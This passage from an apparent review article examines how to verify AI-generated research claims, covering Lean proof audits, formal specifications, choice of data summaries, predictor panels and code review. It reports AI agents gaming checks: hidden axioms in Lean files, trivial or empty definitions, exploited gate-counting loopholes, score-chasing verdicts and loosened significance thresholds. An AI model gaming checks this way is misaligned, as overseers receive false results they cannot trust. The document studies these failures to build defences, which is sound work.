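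*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also uses AlphaEvolve and leaves this step to people. AlphaEvolve proposes constructions that pass a finite set of tests, and mathematicians supply the proofs.

### Symbolic checkers that take shortcuts

A checker that uses symbolic algebra and always gives the same answer for the same input can still be inexact. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained language models to disprove false statements. They made each statement by removing one condition from a true theorem. A language model then wrote a Python checker for each of the 4,707 statements. A candidate counterexample, called a witness, must meet the remaining conditions and violate the conclusion.

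One theorem gives x⁴ − 2(a + b)x² + (a − b)² = 0 as the simplest polynomial equation that √a + √b satisfies when none of a, b and ab is a perfect square. After the researchers removed the condition on a, a model offered a = 1 and b = 2 as a counterexample to the altered statement. The formula then gives x⁴ − 6x² + 1 = 0, but 1 + √2 also satisfies the simpler equation x² − 2x − 1 = 0. A few lines of algebra confirm the counterexample exactly.

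Other statements concern infinite groups or arbitrary functions, which are harder to test. For these, the checkers sometimes rely on rules of thumb or finite simplifications, which Zouak and colleagues acknowledge are incomplete in theory. They measured how well the checkers work in practice by having one of the authors judge 177 witnesses independently:

| Checker's verdict | Witnesses | Author agreed | Author disagreed |
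|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 101 | 99 | 2 |
| Reject | 76 | 74 | 2 |

The checkers were right in 173 cases (97.7%), with two false accepts and two false rejects. One falsely accepted witness met the conditions but did not contradict the conclusion, and the other used a badly constructed number system. One false reject was a valid witness, but the language model that wrote it had followed a misleading description of the required format. In the other, the altered statement was still true, and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample exists.

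Zouak and colleagues say that none of the four errors came from a faulty checker. That is reasonable for the two false rejects, but a checker is faulty if it accepts a witness without a broken conclusion, because that is the property it is meant to test. The sample was also small, and there was no second judge. Two errors in 101 acceptances are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. But 146 of the 177 witnesses came from models trained to satisfy these checkers, so the audit had a fair chance of finding exploits, and it found no sign of them.

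### Errors that exact arithmetic cannot remove

An exact check eliminates rounding and sampling error for the property it tests, if its own code is correct. *NeuralCert* (2026), which uses exact certificates to prove limits on error-correcting codes, reports that an early version of its program shifted a matrix by one column and returned 32.0000887 instead of 32. The researchers found the bug by testing structural properties that the calculation should always preserve. Reproducing published values did not reveal it. They fixed the program before running the reported experiments.

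A program can pass an exact check and still fail in ways the check doesn't cover. One of AutoModSAT's solvers, tuned on cryptography problems, solved none of 20 problems about allocating processor memory within the time limit, while the original solver solved about six. The certificates were not meant to test speed on other kinds of problems. Gallego's cryptography kernels had to match the expected output bit for bit, but one contained a wrong constant in a branch that the search never ran.

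A claim to a new record also depends on what others have already found. In another of Ganesan's experiments, an agent set out to beat a published record of 215 words for a type of error-correcting code. A second agent found that a public leaderboard already listed a code with 223 words. An exact checker would have accepted that code as valid and larger than 215, and the system could have announced it as a discovery.

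The score can also rank valid solutions in the wrong order. In the sorting-network experiment, the agent that wrote the checker entered the score range backwards, so larger networks scored higher. The record of 180 comparators scored 0.455, and a valid network with 179 would have scored 0.364. The system reports its highest-scoring solution, so it would have left a new record unreported. None of the automatic checks detected the error. Ganesan recommends confirming before the search that, among known solutions, the better ones receive better scores.

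An error in translating the problem is harder to detect, because every later step can be correct. One of AutoModSAT's datasets comes from engineers who need to know whether two circuits always give the same output. They translate the question into a formula that is satisfiable only if some input makes the circuits differ. If the translation leaves out the part where the circuits differ, the solver will report that the formula is unsatisfiable, and drat-trim will accept the proof because it is valid for that formula, even though the circuits are not equivalent.

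## Requiring a machine-checked proof of the right statement

A claim about every prime or every input needs a proof. Language models can write long proofs, but a long proof can contain a mistake that takes an expert weeks to find. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step, if someone has written both the statement and the proof in its formal language. This check stops nearly all wrong proofs, but it can still let through a correct proof of the wrong statement.

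### What the kernel checks

Many AI systems for mathematics use Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains more than 250,000 theorems. This is a complete Lean theorem:

    theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The rest is the *proof term*, here a pair containing the second half of the assumption h, followed by the first half. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list" in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a program never puts a word where it needs a number.

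The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that does this check. People and language models rarely write proof terms by hand. They usually use *tactics*, commands that search for a term. A tactic can have bugs, but the kernel still checks the term the tactic produces.

Every proof rests on *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
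- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty.

A Lean file can add its own axioms. It can also contain `sorry`, a placeholder for any missing proof or definition. Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` and prints only a warning.

If the kernel has no bug, its acceptance of a proof means that the formal statement follows from the axioms under the file's definitions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the formal statement may still not match the original problem, and that the software around the kernel may report a success the kernel never confirmed. The second problem occurred in Lean versions before 4.20.0, where a bug in a tactic called `apply?` could make an unfinished proof look complete. At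 least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug.

### An audit in five steps

A person who receives a Lean proof from a search can check it as follows:

1. Freeze the statement and every definition it uses, before the search starts.
2. Compile the candidate's file.
3. List the axioms that the proof depends on.
4. Compare the theorem in the file with the frozen one, including the definitions.
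5. Recheck everything in a clean environment.

Freezing the statement means storing it where the generator cannot edit it, along with the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, because library definitions change between versions. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for control problems. A language model first proposes a function that should certify that a system is stable or safe. Software then builds the theorem statements from that function and the problem's description, and the proving agent can write only the body of each proof.

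Compiling catches most faulty proofs. For the third step, Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a proof depends on, including those used by the theorems it cites. The auditor should run it from a separate file, because code in the candidate can change how Lean reads later lines. Any axiom beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation. The list also shows uses of `sorry` and of the tactic `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts the result, even though known compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of false statements.

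Searching the file for the word "axiom" is not enough. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which two AI coding agents submitted files that compiled but avoided the real proof. One file added an axiom without the word appearing in its text. Lean's own list of the axioms a proof depends on still includes such an axiom.

The fourth step catches a proof of a different theorem that looks the same as the intended one. In another example from Xin and colleagues, a file defines its own function called `sqrt`, which returns its input unchanged, and then proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. The name and notation match Mathlib's square root, and the proof is valid for the function in the file, so only a comparison of the underlying definitions reveals the difference.

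The last step is necessary because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and these can insert a theorem that the kernel has never checked. *Replaying* the file sends every declaration through the kernel from a fresh start, so a declaration that skipped the check the first time then fails.

### Four tools and what they leave out

Several programs automate parts of this audit. AXLE, a free online service from the company Axiom Math, has a strict check called `verify_proof`. Xin and colleagues, who built AXLE, timed this check against two alternatives on 1,000 requests from the service's own traffic.

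| Tool | Compares with a frozen statement | Replays through the kernel | Median time | Main gap or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | No | Yes | Not in the test | Passes a valid proof of the wrong theorem |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | 10.1 seconds | Rejected 7 proofs that the next two accepted |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | 95.7 seconds | No verdict within 10 minutes on 62 requests |
| AXLE | Yes | No | 0.97 seconds | Passes a theorem that skipped the kernel |

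Lean has included lean4checker since version 4.28.0, under the name leanchecker. The seven proofs that SafeVerify rejected all used private helper definitions. Lean adds the file name to the stored names of these definitions, so helpers with identical content looked different in the frozen file and the candidate's file.

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which both gave a verdict, but 880 of those verdicts were rejections, so the agreement supports AXLE, the faster tool, less than it seems to. None of the other 58 was a false accept, but the true share of false accepts among AXLE's acceptances could still be about 5%. The requests also came from ordinary users of the service, and Xin and colleagues recommend adding a stricter checker for hostile or outside code.

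A search loop belongs in that category because of its selection pressure. At the speeds measured on the test machine, checking 10,000 candidates would take about six and a half hours with AXLE and about four and a half days with Comparator. It is therefore sensible to run AXLE inside the loop and Comparator on every result someone wants to claim.

### A true statement that is too weak

All four tools can pass a theorem that nobody would want. Euclid proved that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. Here is a plausible formal version, with a complete proof:

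    theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p :=
      ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩

The arrow means "if ... then", so the theorem is that some number p exists such that if p is larger than n, then p is prime. The proof uses p = 0. Zero is never larger than n, so the statement holds without proving anything about primes. Euclid's theorem needs "and" in place of the arrow, so that p is both larger than n and prime.

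If the auditor froze the version with the arrow, this proof passes all five steps. Replacing `Nat.Prime p` with `False`, which no number satisfies, exposes the problem. The same proof still compiles, so it cannot have established anything about primes. If the statement used "and" instead of the arrow, this replacement would make the theorem false, and no proof of it could exist.

Number types cause subtler errors. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose the claim is that two constructions have the same size, and someone formalizes it as `a - b = 0`, where a and b are the sizes. For integers this means that a equals b, but for natural numbers it means only that a is no larger than b, so the theorem can hold even when the sizes differ. Lean also defines division by zero and the real square root of −1 as 0.

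Ammanamanchi and colleagues found errors like these in benchmarks that other researchers had used to score theorem provers. The formal version of one problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, required N to be the smallest period of a sequence by ruling out every smaller number as a period. But the formal definition makes 0 a period of every sequence, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any combinatorics. Another problem required proving an inequality and identifying when its two sides are equal, but the formal version omitted the second part.

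The researchers ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the software proved the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions conflict. These totals count a problem more than once if it appears in several versions, and many of the other warnings may be harmless. Among the proven defects, false formal statements cause false rejects because they have no proof, while contradictory assumptions cause false accepts.

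One problem in ProverBench was wrong before it was formalized. It gave x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ as the solution of an equation, but the correct formula swaps x and u, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have kept the mistake.

### Five failures in a row

An auditor can freeze a statement only if somebody trustworthy has written one. In many projects a language model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, so Comparator has no trusted statement to use as a reference. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) shows what can go wrong. Its project, AViD Journal, has a language model write a mathematical article's theorems in Lean and then searches for earlier versions of the same results. In runs on real articles, Porto asked only for statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

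The first run produced five empty files. An empty file compiles because it contains no errors, so Porto began requiring at least one definition or theorem.

The model then had to define a *congruent number*, a whole number that is the area of a right triangle with rational sides. It wrote `def CongruentNumber := True`, which captures none of that meaning. The file passed because the rule counted definitions without checking their content, so Porto changed the prompt to warn the model against trivial definitions.

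For the same article, the model next wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem, which was what Porto needed. The definition satisfied the new instruction, which concerned the quality of definitions, and the file still met the requirement of one definition or theorem.

In the fourth failure, the declarations were present, but one definition had `sorry` as its body. Its name and type looked normal, so a check of the file's outline found nothing missing. The check had to forbid `sorry` in definitions but allow it in proofs, because every theorem in these runs ended with `sorry`.

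The fifth file had sound definitions and a theorem with no hidden gap. But the article's theorem was an equivalence, "A holds exactly when B holds", and the Lean version covered only one direction. A program that reads only the file cannot detect that the other direction is missing.

Better tools would have stopped some of these failures. Listing the axioms that each definition depends on, one definition at a time, would reveal a `sorry` in its body. Trying to prove that every number is congruent would expose the second failure, because the proof would succeed at once. The fifth is harder to find because that requires a comparison with the original article.

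Porto checked seven compiled files against the theorems they were meant to represent and judged four faithful. In one of the other three, the theorem concerned an event in a random network, but the language model had defined the event as the set of all possible outcomes, so it always happened. All four faithful files came from articles that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known, while the other three came from a comparison group. Porto had chosen the model for its success on the withdrawn articles, and the comparison articles may have had harder theorems. With one judge and seven files, the audit gives no reliable error rate, but it shows that counting compiled files can overstate the number of correct translations.

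### A frozen specification for quantum programs

Even when people write the statement themselves, the search can exploit flaws in it. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, had teams of Gemini 4 agents look for quantum programs that use fewer resources. Some of these programs need thousands of error-corrected qubits, so no existing quantum computer can run them and no ordinary computer can simulate them. Tests therefore could not show whether they were correct.

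For each problem, the researchers wrote a specification in Lean with gaps for the program, its resource use and the proofs. In one problem, the program had to simulate an alpha particle moving through hydrogen fuel, with an error of at most 0.01 for every physically allowed state of the electrons. Resource use was the number of qubits times the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on an error-corrected machine.

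An external verifier then replayed every submission in a clean environment, using Comparator. A submission passed only if it met three conditions:

- The theorems, and every definition they depend on, matched the frozen specification.
- The proofs used only the three standard axioms and no `sorry`.
- The cost in the proved theorem worked out to the cost that the agents had claimed.

The researchers report a program for the hydrogen problem that uses 11.8 times fewer resources than the best earlier design. The verifier also rejected candidates with broken proofs and candidates whose resource figures came from inaccurate scripts.

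Requiring a proof could not stop candidates that exploited the specification. Some used the way it counted Toffoli gates, a common building block of quantum programs, to lower their score without improving the circuit. Their proofs were valid, and their scores were correct under the rules as written. The researchers and agent teams closed such loopholes by revising the specification. A revision changes the statement to be proved, so any result proved under the old specification needs a new check.

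Lean also did not check every part of the headline claims. For a model of an enzyme that breaks down medicines, the new program is reported to need 2.49 times less computation than the old one. Lean checked the figure for the new program, but the researchers calculated the figure for the old one from published papers, adding recent improvements and adjusting for a slightly harder task. Using the original published figure would have given a ratio of about 5.2. The researchers chose the more cautious comparison, but nothing in the Lean proof required it. In a separate problem about searching lists, the proved speed-ups hold for all sufficiently long lists, so a reader interested in a particular length would have to find out whether it is long enough.

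### Auditors who write wrong code

The Toffoli loophole was discovered because a search happened to exploit it. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) look for such loopholes on purpose. They produced formal specifications for 500 bug reports from real Python projects, taken from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Language models that could see the correct repair drafted the specifications, and each draft then had to pass a series of checks.

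One report described a plotting library that cut off parts of its charts. The repaired code has to compute the smallest box that contains a set of points. The specification requires that every point lie inside the box and that each of the four sides touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an enormous box would pass verification.

The mechanical gates test for gaps of this kind. The correct repair must pass verification, and the original faulty code must fail it. The software also changes the correct program one operator at a time, for example turning "less than" into "greater than", and most of the altered programs must fail too.

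Language models then audit the specification. Some try to write a wrong program that still verifies, which would prove the specification too weak. Others look for an input on which the specification conflicts with the repaired code, which would prove it too strong. The researchers check these attempts by running the verifier on each program and the real code on each input, rather than relying on the models' judgment. If even one attempt succeeds, the specification is revised.

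This method is the formal counterpart of the near-misses that Zhang and colleagues used to test checkers, and it has the same limit.

Ma and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications from only the bug report and the unrepaired code. Three auditors judged the results, and only 56% passed on average across three verification systems. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of the specifications, was leaving out behaviour that the bug report required, often because the repair involved several functions and the specification covered too few of them. Only about 4% would have accepted a faulty version of a function they covered. An auditor who checks only what is written would miss the omissions, so the first job is to list everything the claim requires and find the line that covers each item.

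A good specification is worth the effort. Given one, the model fixed 94% to 96% of the bugs, as measured by the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 85% without one. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better at fixing bugs than it did without one.

Proofs about software have a further gap, because a proof can cover every input to a model of the program while the match between the model and the real program has only been tested. The verifiers in SWE-Proof cannot process a whole Python project, so they check a translation of the new code and take the behaviour of existing functions as axioms. These axioms would appear in an axiom list, but they are legitimate only if they are true of the real functions. Ma and colleagues tested the axioms on random and hand-picked inputs, and compared a runnable version of each translation with the real code on at least 100,000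 inputs.

### Statements that someone still has to read

AI systems now produce formal proofs faster than people can read the statements. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. For those manuscripts, a referee has to check the whole argument. With a Lean proof, the referee only has to check the statement, its definitions and its axioms, but even at one hour per manuscript, checking 722 of them would take one person about 18 working weeks.

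The hour may not be enough when the claim depends on a long chain of definitions. Shirobokov and colleagues cite two AI-generated papers from later that month, neither peer-reviewed, on the *exponential time hypothesis*. Roughly, the hypothesis is that solving the hardest satisfiability problems with three conditions per clause must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's paper claims that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic's presents a faster algorithm with a Lean formalization.

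In Lean, it is trivial to prove that some function gives the right answer for every such formula, because the axioms allow a function to exist without any method of computing it. The substance of the claim therefore depends on how running time is defined. If a formalization counted a large computation as a single step, its theorem could be true without refuting the hypothesis. A flawed count of Toffoli gates similarly made the agents' circuits look more efficient. A reader should therefore check the definition of a step before reading the proof.

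Two people can share some of this reading. One translates the formal statement back into words without seeing the original claim, and the other compares the translation with that claim. Known examples also help. A definition of "congruent number" should include 6, the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and exclude 1. These checks can reveal a mismatch, but passing them all does not prove that the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim. Ma and colleagues state that no guarantee can connect a specification to an intention expressed in ordinary language, because the kernel can compare only formal objects and the original claim is not formal.

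## Fixing the evidence before an empirical claim is checked

A proof can't establish how a physical system behaves or whether a policy raised employment. Algebra can rule out a hidden dip between the grid points of a known function, but measurements come without a formula. A checker has to test empirical claims against data, and it usually works on a summary of the data, such as an average, a regression or a set of integrals. Whoever chooses the summary can change the verdict without changing the data or the checker.

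A statistical test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of datasets that contain no effect. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI coding agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Each test could have been valid if the agent had chosen it in advance, but the agents chose what to test after examining the data.

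### Twelve summaries of the same data

In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, Oikonomou and Raonic (2026) isolate the choice of summary in equation discovery, the search for the differential equation behind a set of measurements. For example, smoke in a steady wind drifts and spreads out, so the equation for its density u needs one term for the drift (the slope of u) and one for the spreading (the curvature of u).

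The checker has a library of eight possible terms and tries every combination of one, two or three of them, 92 in all. Five of the six simulated systems follow a law in this library. The sixth needs a term that the library lacks. The checker works in four steps:

1. Multiply the data by smooth weighting curves, called test functions, and integrate. This avoids computing slopes from noisy measurements.
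2. Fit each of the 92 combinations to about half of the integrals and measure its misfit on the rest. A misfit of 0 is perfect, and a misfit near 1 means that the combination explains almost nothing.
3. Pick the combination with the lowest misfit, after adding a small penalty for each term.
4. Report "identified" if the misfit is at most 0.05 and three further conditions hold, "outside the library" if it is at least 0.20, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

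The agent only picks one of twelve summaries, which combine 7, 13 or 25 time samples with 2, 3, 4 or 5 test functions. It can't change the data, the library, the checker or the thresholds. Its score is 10 points for a definite verdict, either an identification or a rejection of the library, plus a margin. The margin is at most 1 for an identification but grows with the misfit for a rejection, up to 4, so a rejection with a misfit above 0.40 outscores any identification.

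In one case, the true law has the same two terms as the smoke equation, and both are in the library:

| Summary | Lowest misfit | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 samples, 5 test functions | 0.953 | Outside the library (wrong) | 13.77 |
| 25 samples, 2 test functions | 0.006 | Identified (right) | 10.87 |

Of the twelve summaries, nine identify the right law, two are inconclusive, and one rejects the library but gets the highest score. An agent that followed the score would report that the known terms can't explain the data, which in a real project would be a claim of new physics.

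The cause is a numerical error. The fifth test function, sin(5πs), swings up and down five times as s runs from 0 to 1. Its integral is 0.127, but Simpson's rule, which the checker uses, gives 0.252 from seven evenly spaced samples. With 25 samples, the error is about 0.1%. Such an error in the integrals makes even the true law fit badly, and the checker's output looks the same as it would if the law were missing a term.

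### Choosing by score, by agreement or in advance

Oikonomou and Raonic compared three ways of choosing the summary. The first takes the summary with the highest score. The second requires the summaries with 2, 3, 4 and 5 test functions to all return the same definite verdict at some number of time samples, including the same terms if they identify a law. If no number of samples meets this condition, the rule abstains. The third always uses 25 samples and 5 test functions.

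They tested these on 1,800 cases, covering every combination of the six systems, 50 random seeds and six noise settings. They then repeated the comparison on PDEBench, a public collection of physics simulations.

| Data | Choice of summary | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six systems | Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 | 100% |
| Six systems | Four summaries agree | 1,435 | 3 | 362 | 79.89% |
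| Six systems | Fixed, 25 samples | 1,442 | 41 | 317 | 82.39% |
| PDEBench | Highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| PDEBench | Four summaries agree | 645 | 0 | 255 | 71.67% |
| PDEBench | Fixed, 25 samples | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

On the six systems, choosing by score rejected the library every time, which was right only in the 300 cases where the library lacked a term. When the researchers varied two constants in the scoring formula on a separate set of cases, the best settings reduced wrong rejections from 180 of 180 to 13 of 180. But they found those settings by looking at the right answers, which a user with an open problem doesn't have.

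The agreement rule made 3 errors, compared with 41 for the fixed summary, but gave slightly fewer definite verdicts. All three errors occurred when seven-sample summaries agreed on a wrong rejection. A reference summary with 49 samples was wrong on the same cases, so more data of the same kind would not have exposed the errors. The four summaries also share test functions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent checks.

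On PDEBench, whose data describe two substances that react and spread in two dimensions, the fixed summary did better instead. It was right in all 900 cases. The agreement rule made no errors, but it abstained in 255 cases, including all 180 in which the researchers had removed one substance's diffusion term from the library.

Choosing by score also led to a different kind of error on PDEBench. Of the 72 errors, 69 were false identifications, in which the checker accepted a law with no diffusion term. All 69 used the summary with 25 samples and two test functions, which had never wrongly rejected the library in the first 1,500 cases. The wrong law had a median misfit of 0.0033, lower than the right law's 0.0086 under the fixed summary. A summary that is safe for one kind of system can therefore be unsafe for another, and a low misfit doesn't show that it is safe.

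Neither agreement nor a fine summary can correct a checker that is wrong for the problem. The main tests used noise of at most 0.5%. At 5% noise, the agreement rule was wrong in 155 of 240 cases, and the 49-sample reference was wrong in 158. In a trial on a wider range of two-dimensional systems, the agreement rule gave 6,761 definite verdicts on cases where the library was complete, and all of them were wrong. The researchers had required the checker to do well on known cases with its finest summary before they relied on any comparison. It was right on only 57% of those cases, so they treated the trial as a failure of the checker. Of four planned transfers to new data, only PDEBench met this requirement.

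### How the stated goal changed the choice

The score-maximising agent in these tests was a simple program. Oikonomou and Raonic also gave three Claude models the twelve summaries, with their verdicts and scores, and varied the stated goal. The table shows the number of wrong verdicts in the 180 cases where the library contained the true law.

| Goal in the prompt | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
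|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Be decisive | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Maximise the score | 174 | 144 | 102 |
| Report missing physics | 179 | 180 | 180 |

The models could evidently pick a sound summary, since they usually did when the prompt asked for accuracy. When the prompt asked for the highest score, Opus 4.8 made the most errors because it followed the score most closely, so a more capable generator can make a bad score more harmful.

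When asked in separate prompts which summary was least trustworthy, Opus 4.8 named the one with seven samples and five test functions in 188 of 216 cases. When told to report missing physics, it chose that summary in 175 of those 188. The other two models showed the same pattern. Because these were separate calls, the result does not show that a model distrusted a summary when choosing it. It does suggest an easy precaution, asking a model with no stake in the verdict to rank the summaries by trustworthiness before anyone runs the checker.

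All three models came from one company, and each made a single choice from a fixed list. The experiment doesn't cover an agent that builds its own summaries, which would have many more ways to reach a wrong verdict.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

Fixing the summary determines which data the checker uses, but the test may still support a weaker claim than the one the user wants to make. For example, a law can predict new measurements well without being the law that produced them.

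*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tests the two claims separately. The study simulates familiar physical systems and altered versions of them. In one altered version, gravity falls with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and in another, air resistance grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. An AI agent sees a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to report a law. One program compares the law's predictions with a later stretch of the same motion and with motion from a new starting point. Another checks whether the law has the right mathematical form.

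| Altered world | Predictions passed | Right mechanism found |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In one drag run, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent reported linear drag because it was simpler. The linear law passed both prediction tests. Friction makes such errors hard to see because a moving body slows down under either law, and the two paths end up close together. In the gravity world, the agent usually found the right exponent, but its predictions failed. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the other constants accumulated over several orbits.

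Only 23 of the 60 planned runs had been attempted, all with one agent, so these counts show that both kinds of failure occur but don't give reliable rates. They also show why a held-out case can still be uninformative. A test can support a claim about mechanism only if it includes conditions under which the rival laws predict different results. If the two drag laws give the same force at a speed of 1, they differ by a factor of four at a speed of 10, so a test with a much higher starting speed would separate them.

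### Checkers that are themselves predictions

Sometimes a search can't use measurements because each one would take a laboratory days or weeks. In drug discovery, for example, a docking program estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, and the search keeps the molecules with the best estimates. *Beyond Affinity* (2026) adds a separate check on the predicted position of the molecule, because physically impossible positions can score well in Vina, a widely used docking program.

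Some researchers compare docking scores with laboratory results before using the scores to guide a search for molecules. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) did this with 60 molecules known to bind the protein BRD4. The correlation was modest, and the paper describes it as sufficient to guide a search. It would only weakly support a claim that the top-scoring molecule binds well, because selecting for high scores favours molecules whose scores overstate how well they bind.

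Holding out proteins doesn't solve this. In *PMO-Dock*, Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) tuned four search methods on some tasks and tested them on others, many involving new proteins or new starting molecules. This shows whether a method can find high-scoring molecules on an unfamiliar task. But the same docking program scores both groups of tasks, so a molecule can score well on either because of an error in the program.

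A second predictor can expose such errors if it makes different ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, tested this on RNA, a molecule that folds as its bases pair up. A search program looked for sequences that fold into 60 target shapes with crossing pairs, known as pseudoknots. It improved its sequences by testing them with the folding predictor pKiss, and found sequences that passed for 43 of the 60 targets. The researchers then ran those 43 sequences through two predictors that the search had not used. For comparison, they did the same with sequences from DesiRNA, an existing design program that minimises the molecule's free energy and doesn't optimise for pKiss. DesiRNA's sequences passed pKiss on the same 43 targets.

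| Predictor that confirms the design | Search program (optimised for pKiss) | DesiRNA |
|---|---|---|
| pKiss | 43 | 43 |
| ProbKnot | 2 | 26 |
| ShapeKnots | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

The DesiRNA column shows that ProbKnot could confirm many designs for these targets, so the gap between 2 and 26 suggests that the search exploited errors specific to pKiss. The gap isn't proof, because the two programs also differ in other ways.

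Requiring predictors to agree is a stricter test because a design that exploits one predictor's error passes the others only if they share that error. The test becomes weaker once the search uses the second predictor too. When the researchers rebuilt the program to satisfy both pKiss and ProbKnot, 34 to 37 of its 60 designs passed both, but only 3 to 8 also passed ShapeKnots. At least one predictor has to be kept out of the search, and the system must commit to its final design before anyone runs that predictor.

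The three predictors are not independent. They share assumptions about the energy of folded RNA, and pKiss and ShapeKnots tend to be right on the same natural molecules. The panel is also very strict. The three together recovered the known crossing pairs in only about 1% of 80 natural pseudoknots. A design that fails the panel may therefore still fold correctly, and Chen and colleagues treat disagreement as an abstention. To test whether the panel could separate better designs from worse ones, they ran two design programs, written by language models, that optimised for the same two predictors as the rebuilt program. In 951 paired runs where both programs' designs passed those two predictors, 29% of the language models' designs also passed ShapeKnots, compared with 9.5% of the rebuilt program's, so the panel can rank methods, although confirming a fold still requires a laboratory.

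### Writing the rules down first

The practical rule is to fix the summary, the thresholds and the abstention rule before any verdict is known:

1. Run the checker on known cases of the same kind as the real data, using the finest summary available. If it is often wrong, stop and replace it.
2. Use these cases to choose one summary or one agreement rule. If the checker is a predictor, choose which other predictors to keep out of the search.
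3. Write down the thresholds for accepting, rejecting and abstaining, and the conditions under which the test must distinguish rival explanations.
4. Put these choices in code that the generator can't edit.
5. Run that code once on the reserved data, and report every abstention.

The plan can still allow the amount of data to vary if the stopping rule is written in advance. One of Oikonomou and Raonic's rules starts with seven time samples and compares the verdict from two test functions with the verdict from five. If both give the same definite verdict, testing stops. Otherwise, the comparison is repeated with 13, 25 and finally 49 samples, and the rule abstains if the verdicts still disagree. On 1,800 cases, this rule made 1 error and used 19 samples on average, while always using 49 samples and five test functions produced 23 errors.

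The fourth step matters because an agent that applies its own plan can depart from it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) added a stated belief about the answer to two agents' prompts. One agent changed its conclusions even though its estimates hardly moved. In one run, the test that its plan named as primary was not significant, so it relied on a looser rule. In another, it loosened its significance threshold to include a p-value of 0.10. The other agent never loosened its threshold that far in 20 runs.

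Fixing everything in advance prevents the agent from following up what it finds in the data. Gunsilius and colleagues offer a correction for analyses that an agent has already chosen freely. They rerun the agent from the start on many random subsamples of the data and record which analysis it chooses each time. They calculate how often it chooses the original analysis, first across all subsamples and then across only those where that analysis looks at least as significant as it first did. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by the second frequency divided by the first.

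In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it still chose its reported analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Correcting for this selection would raise a reported p-value of 0.03 to about 0.07. In simulations, the correction reduced false findings to nearly 5%. The agents' own corrections for multiple tests did not work, because the list of tests they corrected for also depended on the data. The correction for selection requires an agent that selects analyses in a stable way and a prompt that nobody revised after seeing results, because a person's choices can't be replayed.

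## Reviewing and reproducing the results that pass

A candidate can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, and the paper about it can contain errors even when the candidate is right. To catch these errors, a second agent can read the code, someone can rerun the result and compare it with the paper, researchers can try the method in a new setting, and an expert can judge whether the work supports its conclusion. Each step usually takes more resources than the one before, so it makes sense to do them in that order and drop a candidate at the first failure.

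### A second agent reads the code

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built this kind of review into Vesper, a search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. Vesper's generator is a coding agent that can open files, run the checker and fix its own errors. After the checker scores a candidate, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper keeps flagged candidates out of the pool of programs it picks from to improve, so later candidates don't inherit the exploit.

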